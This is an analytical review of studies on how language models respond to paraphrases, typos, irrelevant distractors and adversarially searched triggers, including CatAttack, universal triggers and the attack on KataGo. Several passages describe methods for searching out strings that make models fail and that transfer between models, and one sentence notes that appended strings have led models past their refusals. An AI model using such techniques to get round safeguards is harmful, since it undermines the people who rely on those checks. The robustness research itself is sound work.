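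With the original instructions, 99 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON. With two of the three paraphrases, only 31 percent did. The model still chose the same category as before about 95 percent of the time, nearly matching its consistency across three runs of identical instructions (98 percent of items). In one example, it still labelled a golf story "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern. Five other models kept their categories and format fairly steady. Only Olmo-3-7B was also unstable in its categories, even when the instructions stayed the same.

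If a company's software depends on the JSON, a reply it can't read is still a failure, whatever answer the model gave in it. But this kind of failure is easier to handle, because software can detect broken JSON at once and ask again, which it can't do with a well-formatted wrong answer. If rewording mainly breaks formats, it counts against the small-change claim but much less against the warning claim.

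### When a synonym changes the question

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the findings that paraphrasing has mild effects. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, from tiny open ones to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that another model had rewritten with either synonyms or a different sentence structure. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, and new sentence structures by only 1.6. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language.

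The paper's own example suggests a simpler explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the version with synonyms, the correct option is "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" has become "Anticipation-benefit". Psychologists use "hierarchy of needs" as a fixed name. Replacing each word with a synonym produces a phrase that textbooks don't use, and a student who had learned the theory could reasonably hesitate. The rewriting model was told to keep technical terms, but the paper doesn't report that anyone checked whether it did.

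The pattern of losses fits this explanation. All 18 models that scored above 60 percent on the original questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, though they came from different companies and differed greatly in size. The ranking of models hardly changed. If each model had trouble with different words, we might expect the losses to vary more, whereas questions that had become harder or unclear would hurt every competent model by a similar amount. The paper's finding that larger models lost more on MMLU is partly a floor effect, because a model with 13 percent accuracy can lose at most 13 points.

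One of the paraphrases in Brittlebench also changed the words. GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and people rated the rewrites highly. Claude lost 0.1 points, and the three Qwen models lost between 0.2 and 0.6. The gap between these losses and the 7.7 points probably has more to do with the quality of the synonyms than with the models.

Kostić and colleagues found smaller losses when the answers appeared in a passage. On SQuAD, a reading test, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on a measure that counts shared words, and by about 1.8 points on one that credits answers with a similar meaning. The rewriting left the answers unchanged, so the "ladder of necessities" problem could not arise, but grading still accounted for about half of the apparent loss.

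Opinion questions avoid the problem of damaged answer options because their options are always "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, wrote 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases validated by people. Of the five models tested, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to paraphrasing. The questions have no correct answers, so the test measures only consistency, but it supports the view that models are sensitive to careful paraphrasing and that some are more sensitive than others.

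### Misspelled, scrambled and oddly split text

A few typing errors leave no doubt about which word the writer meant, so they are a fairer test of small changes than bad synonyms. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that keyboard errors at the higher of two intensities lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The average loss across all kinds of change at that intensity was 0.6 to 1.8 points.

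*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on working out what a user wanted, the same task as with the two customers. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Typing errors lowered it by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by between 6.9 and 26 points for other competitive models. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean text, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B's. The test used one random set of errors on 500 messages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. This pair of models is a good example of Bush and colleagues' warning that good performance within tolerance is no evidence against brittleness.

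*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger loss for a newer commercial model. With keyboard errors at a rate of 10 percent, GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any frontier configuration tested, although its accuracy on clean text was almost the same as in standard mode. Accuracy fell most on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and least on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The thinking mode's large loss conflicts with the small benefit that Romanou and colleagues found from written reasoning, but the sample of 100 questions per task is small, and the two tests used different models, tasks and error settings. Whether reasoning helps with misspelled text may well depend on the task, because in a calculation, one misread quantity at the start makes every later step wrong.

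*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* also checked the probabilities that models assigned to their answers. These became less accurate for all six models as the text got worse. Under keyboard errors, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell less at the higher intensity than at the lower one, but its probabilities continued to worsen, which a count of right answers alone would not have shown.

Models also sometimes do strikingly well on altered text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 had to restore sentences in which the letters of every word were in random order. It recovered about 96 percent of the original text by the paper's measure, compared with 73 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13 percent for the open model Falcon-180B. Scrambling can make distinct words identical, as with "form" and "from", and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) measures how often this happens. GPT-4 could use the rest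 of the sentence to tell such words apart. A system that only matched familiar strings of tokens could not have restored these sentences, because scrambling replaces nearly all the tokens.

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of tokens by giving three models the usual text of 20 benchmarks, split into tokens in unusual ways. Software normally splits a given word in one fixed way, but the token list allows others. For example, "cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. A model that had learned nothing about spelling should fail badly, since these token sequences would have been rare or absent in its training data.

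Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93 percent of its original performance when the software split words at random and 91 percent when it split them into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 88 and 79 percent, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73 and 62 percent. The models that scored better on normal text also lost less of their performance. In some tasks, unusual splits improved the results. Grouping digits from right to left, as people do with thousands, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 37 to 70 percent.

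Performance fell, on average, as the pieces became smaller. This is one of the clearest cases of gradual decline, because the researchers could measure the disturbance by comparing the number of tokens with the usual number, while the text looked the same to a reader. OLMo's loss of more than a quarter is too large to call graceful, but it was still gradual. These results also make it unlikely that strange tokens alone cause the worst failures under misspelling; the missing or misleading letters must matter too.

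### Patients and clinicians

Small changes of wording could have serious consequences in medicine, where people writing about their symptoms are often tired, frightened or using a second language. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that models often "break down" when the sentence structure changes and that rewording a question can change the diagnosis. In one example, a model correctly diagnoses a chronic lung disease in a 72-year-old smoker, then answers "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) after the wording changes.

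The measured effects are smaller than the warning implies. Alkaeed gave 100 medical exam questions to five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the much older BioBERT. Valid responses made up 98 to 99 percent of the total for the original questions, about 96 percent after single terms were substituted and 93 to 95 percent after the structure was changed. With 100 questions, these drops amount to a few answers. Some of the changes also altered the meaning. For example, one listed substitution replaces "auscultation", listening to the body's sounds, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed the same when the questions contained three wrong characters.

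Kostić and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence, from more and newer models. They used AMEGA, a set of 20 cases written by physicians. The model answers open questions about each case, and a grader checks the answers against clinical guidelines. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by 1.25 points out of 50 on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered them by about half a point. These averages are reassuring, but they can't rule out a dangerous change in a single case.

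Exam questions and textbook cases also have tidier wording than real messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is closer to practice. It varies the patient's gender, the writing style and the format of clinical descriptions, then compares the treatment decisions of models with those of human clinicians. The comparison with clinicians matters because such changes aren't always trivial. A different format can hide a symptom or make it seem less serious. A doctor who chose another treatment for that reason would not be making the same mistake as a model that reacted to a stray space.

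## What happens when irrelevant information is added?

A distractor adds irrelevant information to a question without changing the original wording. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's number is 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

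The irrelevant detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. They still count, so the answer remains 190. But OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them, computing 88 − 5 = 83 and then 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. When a school problem mentions that some of the fruit were rotten or eaten, subtracting them is usually right. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned this pattern in training and applied it where it didn't belong. The arithmetic in the wrong solution is correct, and there is no sign in it that one of the steps shouldn't be there.

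### The early tests

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences, one at a time, to 100 school mathematics problems. In a problem about fairground tickets, for example, the added sentence said that a neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station. When code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was 95.0 percent on the original problems and 72.4 percent on the altered ones. It solved only 6 percent of the problems correctly with every added sentence tried.

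The 6 percent is a worst-case score over about 40 versions of each problem, so it was bound to be low. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 30 percent and raised average accuracy to 88.1 percent, so the model did not make many of its mistakes consistently. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also raised average accuracy, but only to 77.8 percent.

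The 95 percent baseline also overstates the model's ability. Shi and colleagues chose problems that the model had solved with at least one of their prompting methods, and its accuracy on unselected problems from the same source was only 60.3 percent. The model had probably solved some of the chosen problems by luck, and almost any change to the text would have made it fail a few of those. Some of the 22.6-point fall may therefore not be due to distraction.

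Mirzadeh and colleagues then built a test, GSM-NoOp, by adding distractors that seem relevant, like the clause about small kiwis. Accuracy fell from 80.7 to 18.0 percent for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, from 94.9 to 63.1 for GPT-4o, and from 92.7 to 77.4 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These drops are much too large to be chance, but that is less clear for the paper's other well-known result, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Larger numbers in the new problems explained part of the change. They did not re-test the distractors.

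A better objection to GSM-NoOp is that some of its distractors are arguably relevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, which seems a fair reading of a badly written question. But o1-preview was simply wrong on another problem, which asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10 percent cheaper last year. It took 10 percent off the correct answer of $291 and answered $261.90.

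### Checking the distractors

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of case. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the re-test used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 classified each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. On the full set, the loss was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 problems with distractors classified as irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

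The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the re-test used the version that was current when the original paper came out. Its loss disappeared even though the model had not improved, so the choice of distractors must explain the difference. The essay concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the questioner wanted the added detail used.

That conclusion is a little too generous to the models. Some of the rejected distractors do change the problem, such as a note that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore, and accepted a very similar one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. An AI judge may call a sentence ambiguous because it tends to mislead AI models, and the filter would then also remove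 fair but difficult distractors. A second AI judge often disagreed with the first and kept 36 percent of the distractors instead of 12 percent, though the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 problems, the margin of error for a model near 95 percent accuracy is about four points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss.

Even so, the re-test considerably weakens the evidence from GSM-NoOp. In many of its problems, the added clause may not be trivial, which makes premise 1 of the argument against graceful degradation doubtful. Where the clause is clearly irrelevant, strong models now seem to lose little accuracy on school mathematics. Similarly, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that newer reasoning models keep high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reason at length.

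### From one distractor to fifteen

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the steady-decline claim in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* by varying the number of distractors from 1 to 15. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts from a diagram of quantities and the calculations that connect them. Software picks out the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, adds quantities that the chain doesn't use, and turns everything into sentences. The researchers therefore know for certain which sentences are irrelevant, even though they look just like the relevant ones. For example, one problem asks how many meat markets a campus has and also gives the number of supermarkets on another campus.

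They tested six models on problems that took two to five steps, with 100 problems for each combination of length and number of distractors. Their main measure, step accuracy, is the share of written solutions in which every equation is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Both models lost 24 percentage points, an average of about 1.7 for each extra distractor.

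Yang and colleagues report that accuracy fell more steeply on longer problems. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok, δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. These exponents should not be taken literally, because a δ of 0.49 implies 3.8 times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, but Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57 to 81 percent, a factor of 1.4.

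Accuracy declines without an obvious sudden drop, which fits the steady-decline claim. Final answers also held up better than the written steps, so someone who only needed the answer would have noticed less of the loss. But GPT-4.1's step accuracy falls to 2 percent, so it matters little that the decline is gradual if ordinary documents contain fifteen irrelevant facts. The experiment also has no condition without distractors, so we can't tell from its curves how much the first one reduces accuracy.

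In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added an average of 2.7 distractors to each of a set of Bangla problems and compared models' results on the clean and altered versions. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers had not changed. The seven open models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On one of the two problem sets, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 54.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B, a standard model, and from 88.0 to 70.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. Across both sets, the two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, while most of the standard models lost 18 to 41.

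The extra reasoning gave some protection, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens as the standard ones. Their output also nearly doubled when the problems contained distractors, from roughly 1,800–2,100 tokens to 3,500–3,800. This increase might serve as a crude warning, since an operator can notice that answers have become slower and more expensive without knowing which ones are wrong.

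Testing in Bangla may make these losses larger than they would be in English. *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 scored at least 6.5 percent higher on school problems in English than on the same problems in Bangla. Distracting details in Bangla also misled both, even though these were the best of the five models tested.

### Longer reasoning, more distraction

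Gema and colleagues tested whether models with time to think notice that a sentence is irrelevant, using questions that hardly need any thought. For example, a prompt begins with the statement that you have a cat and a dog, and ends with the question of how many animals you have. The answer is always 2. The researchers put one to five distractors in between, either numerical statements (such as the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams) or pieces of Python code.

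With the numerical distractors, all the models were almost perfect when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning became longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 85–90 percent. With the Python distractors, it fell to about 80 percent. The written reasoning may explain the drop, since models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Gema and colleagues note that this thoroughness can be desirable, and it would be in a real problem with a hidden clue.

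The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They first told the model how much to reason. They also let it choose, sampled five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. The second method produced the largest drop, with DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five numerical distractors falling from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest. But confusion may have caused both the longer answers and the errors. DeepSeek showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude did, so its smaller loss is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy.

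OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the numerical distractors, perhaps partly because it wrote less. When the counting question was framed like a famous paradox and the researchers set the amount of reasoning, o3 became more accurate as the number of distractors grew. Gema and colleagues suspect that o3 recognized the paradox and assumed the question was hard, and that additional distractors made the paradox harder to recognize. If so, the familiar framing hurt o3's accuracy and more irrelevant text partly restored it, which makes the number of distractors a poor measure of how far a prompt has moved from ideal conditions.

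Ninety percent accuracy is low for a task that only requires counting two objects. The models are capable of this task and can answer correctly with less reasoning, so their errors are evidence against the small-change claim. However, the errors tell us more about the combination of a distractor and long reasoning than about the distractor alone.

### Related text and unrelated text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of adding related and unrelated text. To questions from eleven datasets, it added either a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", which is a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six of the datasets.

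| Dataset | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Question-like passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (questions with retrieved documents) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
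| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

The question-like passages lowered scores by far the most overall, but the drop was 50 points on MuSiQue and less than five on competition mathematics. In MuSiQue the model has to find its evidence in the documents it receives, so a passage written to look like evidence could mislead a human reader too. Lee and colleagues filtered out passages that helped with the question, but that doesn't show that a reader could tell the remaining ones were irrelevant.

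The plainly unrelated text is better evidence against graceful degradation, because a random document has no bearing on a graduate-level science question. Adding one still lowered Gemini's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points. A document is a bigger addition than a sentence, but ignoring it should take no scientific knowledge. Unrelated chat history nearly halved the customer-service score, but an agent has to take its instructions from a conversation, so it may have treated the old chat as part of the customer's request. The experiment also used pass^k to score τ-bench, which makes a moderate loss of reliability look larger.

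The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" is a relative loss in the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. It comes from a small version of DeepSeek R1, whose score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8 percent and pulled down the whole average. The losses are still serious when measured by the ordinary average. For the DeepSeek model, the ordinary average of its eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative loss of about 45 percent. For Gemini, under question-like passages, the ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0 and the harmonic mean from 77.8 to 48.0.

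Related text was also more harmful in other experiments. In GSM-IC, accuracy was 63.1 percent with added sentences on the problem's own topic and 80.7 percent with added sentences on another topic. Al Nazi and colleagues used three kinds of distractor, all connected to the problem: numbers of the same objects belonging to someone else, other properties of the objects, and events that changed nothing, such as a purchase that someone planned but never made. The first kind caused the most errors. To ignore "Rina has 7 apples" in a question about Karim's apples, a model has to keep track of who owns which apples, because the objects are the same.

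Lee and colleagues also sorted their distractors into five groups by how closely they resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Resemblance is a more useful scale than the number of distractors, and the average decline along it looks gradual. But even unrelated text can affect a model's answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Adding the single word "Asia" distracted a model from an answer it had given confidently without it. The same paper found that seemingly irrelevant context sometimes helps, as the results for o3 also suggest. Unrelated text that researchers find by deliberate search can do far more damage than text picked at random.

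Lee and colleagues measured attention, the weights that a network gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They tested one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the counting questions from Gema and colleagues. The model gave much more attention to the distractor when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This is consistent with the distractor causing the errors. But a model that has started to calculate the cat's weight must keep attending to the numbers, so the extra attention may be part of the mistake rather than its cause.

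Giving models a document retriever and a calculator improved their performance on clean prompts but worsened it on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents relying on what their tools return and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

The entropy of the models' output rose steadily as the researchers added up to ten question-like passages, which gives the warning claim some support. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so the models were becoming less certain. An operator who could see the entropy might learn that a prompt is cluttered, but the experiment did not test whether entropy distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

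## What do deliberately searched-for strings add to the evidence?

Researchers chose most of the typing errors, paraphrases and distractors in these experiments before seeing the model's answers. Adversarial strings instead come from a search that keeps only the inputs on which the model fails.

Let *p(x)* be the chance that an input *x* turns up in ordinary use, and *f(x)* the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of *p(x)* × *f(x)* over all possible inputs, whereas a deliberate search targets inputs with a high *f(x)*, however small their *p(x)*. For example, a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten tokens. If only one string in a billion made a model fail, a search would have 10⁴¹ of them to find, but a person who typed ten random tokens would have a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting one. So a search can succeed even when random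 changes to the input almost never make the model fail.

### From altered images to trigger phrases

The first such failures in deep networks came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them by searching for the barely visible change to an image that would maximize a network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Communications of the ACM describes two well-known cases: a network labelled a panda as a gibbon after someone added a pattern of noise to the image, and a network no longer recognized a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that a single faint pattern could cause errors on most natural images and worked across different networks.

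Images are an unusually clear case because researchers can measure the size of a change as a numerical distance between two pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses this distance to define adversarial examples. So for image networks, the claim that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output is false in the worst case.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar attack on text models. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a particular output, whatever input it accompanies. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, triggers lowered accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 percent on the pairs where it does. On the reading test SQuAD, triggers made a model answer 72 percent of "why" questions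 with the same violent phrase. Triggers found on one model also worked on others. Appended strings have since led general models to answer harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse.

### A fact about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, calling their method CatAttack. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, they searched on a weaker model, DeepSeek V3, then tested the altered problems on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family. For each mathematics problem, GPT-4o added a phrase before or after the text, and V3 tried to solve the result. If V3 succeeded, GPT-4o revised the phrase, up to 20 times. V3 had solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems in their original form, and the search made it fail on 574 of these, or 35 percent. R1 got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong, or 20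 percent.

Neither percentage has a proper baseline. V3 had failed on 19 percent of the original problems, so it had probably solved some of the others by luck. If its chance of a mistake was just 2 percent per attempt, 20 attempts at an unchanged problem would produce at least one mistake 33 percent of the time, which is close to the search's success rate. The researchers also checked some of the altered problems counted as R1 failures. Only 60 percent kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80 percent of those. If these shares hold for all 114 problems, about 55 real failures remain, which would halve the transfer rate to roughly 10 percent.

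The researchers then picked three sentences that they could add to any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. They ran each problem several times with and without the additions, on R1 and on a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output. The table shows the error rates. Those for the single sentences are the baseline multiplied by the reported increase.

| Added sentence | R1 errors (%) | Smaller model's errors (%) |
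|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The paper's headline claim, that the triggers roughly triple the error rate, comes from the last row. But a model has three chances to fail in that row and only one in the baseline. Without any trigger, three independent attempts would include at least one mistake 4.4 percent of the time at a 1.5 percent error rate and 8.2 percent of the time at a 2.8 percent error rate, almost the same as the combined scores. A model's mistakes tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the actual figures without triggers would be somewhat lower, and the triggers may well have had some effect. But the combined scores don't establish that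 the triggers tripled the error rate.

The single sentences are a fairer test. The cat sentence had no measured effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by only 0.7 points, although the paper's abstract states that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggestion of 175 doubled R1's error rate, but that means three or four more mistakes in 225 problems.

Some of the examples are also less clear-cut than they look. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to recover the cost, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. When the advice about saving was added, V3 answered $4,625. That is exactly the revenue Kim would need if she saved 20 percent of her profit and repaid the cost from the rest (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). V3 seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem, much as other models did with the small kiwis.

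In another example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper lists V3's change of answer for Bob's weight from 171.43 to 160 as a failure, but 160 is correct. Jim then weighs 40 pounds, and 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of 160.

The suggestion of 175 clearly misled R1 on a geometry problem whose answer is 61. R1 solved the original in 2,346 tokens. With the suggestion, it used 16,420, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". This is a serious mistake, but a person might also take such a question as a hint. R1 also mentions the contradictions in its written solution, which gives the reader a warning.

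Longer answers might also be a warning sign. With a trigger, 28 percent of R1's responses and 26 percent of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than 1.5 times as long as the original response. But a model's answers vary in length even when the prompt doesn't change, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

The same team later presented a larger version of the study. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, it used 1,000 problems from GSM8K and more models, some of which became up to 700 percent more likely to answer wrongly. The summary doesn't give the baselines, so that could mean a rise from 0.5 to 4 percent or from 5 to 40 percent. The larger study is also not an independent replication.

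### Beating a champion by playing badly

Go provides much stronger evidence that a highly skilled system can have an undiscovered failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. Although the opponent loses to amateurs, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans.

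The opponent wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a capture that a human player would easily prevent. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the capture. More computation reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

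Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. Other programs had the same flaw. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, even though amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. Other players have since reproduced the result.

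Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games. The program learned to beat the original opponent, but a retrained one won 56 percent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost 42 percent of games to the last one at the same search setting.
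- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that most language models use. It lost 78 percent of games to an opponent adapted to it.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. But what the program learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over well to the next, although people find the differences slight.

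KataGo plays only Go, so these results don't measure how often general models fail. The attack also takes a long series of strange but legal moves to set up, so it isn't a trivial change to an input. But the results do refute the inference that a system with very high average skill can't fail abruptly. They are also strong evidence against the warning claim, since KataGo's confidence was highest when a warning would have been most useful.

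### When does a rare failure matter?

Engineers normally claim graceful degradation for natural disturbances such as noise, overload or a broken part. A string that causes a failure but that nobody would ever type is not evidence against that claim. It becomes relevant when something raises *p(x)*, the probability that the system receives it as input.

An attacker can select inputs by their effect on the model. If a model approves refunds, a dishonest customer who knows a string that makes it fail will use that string every time, so the average failure rate over honest customers no longer describes the risk. A job applicant does the same kind of search without malice when they keep rewording a CV until a screening program scores it highly.

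Transfer between models makes such searches easier, because people can look for a string on a model they control and use it on one they don't. A second model may also be a poor check on the first, since both may fail on the same input. Wallace and colleagues found transfer on every task they tried, and the Go attack carried over to other programs. CatAttack is weaker evidence of transfer, because few of the extra errors on R1 can be distinguished from chance.

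A failing string also matters if people write similar text by accident. Few will type "zoning tapping fiennes", which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) quotes as an example of the garbled phrases from 2019. That paper looks for triggers that read as sensible English, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already found some that fooled text classifiers. But a natural-looking sentence can still be one nobody has ever written. CatAttack's sentences are closer to ordinary use, because students do ask whether an answer might be around 175. With those sentences, error rates rose by at most 1.5 points for R1 and 2.7 for the smaller model, which is compatible with graceful degradation in ordinary use.

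Critics can object that this misses the point, because a "hidden edge" is a failure nobody has discovered yet. Years of good results with KataGo did not reveal the flaw, and a long record of ordinary use can't rule out similar flaws in a language model. If a system has no failures in a million independent uses, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for the same mix of uses. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not predict its results against one trained to beat it. New users or new kinds of documents could also change the mix without anyone intending harm.

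This objection is right about what a good record can establish, but it goes too far if one failing input counts as proof of brittleness. Almost any complex system has such an input, so by that standard almost nothing would degrade gracefully. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo was bound to have weak spots.

The effort needed to find a failure is a rough guide to how far it lies from ordinary inputs. The attack on KataGo took over 2,000 days of computation on a single graphics processor, so the weakness it exploited was hard to find. CatAttack needed at most 20 attempts per problem, so if the added phrases caused V3's failures, those failures lie very close to ordinary use. Giving V3 the same number of attempts at the unchanged problems would show how many of the failures the phrases caused.

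## Are these changes meaningless to people, and do people ignore them?

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a form of cooperation in which listeners assume that what a speaker says is relevant. When a remark seems out of place, they look for a reason behind it, so a reader who does the same will suppose that the five small kiwis are in the problem for a purpose. An appendix to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* applies this idea to rewording. Replacing "understandable" with the longer "clear and easy to comprehend" hints that the response might be hard to follow, which could make a judge stricter, even though the two phrases seem to mean the same thing.

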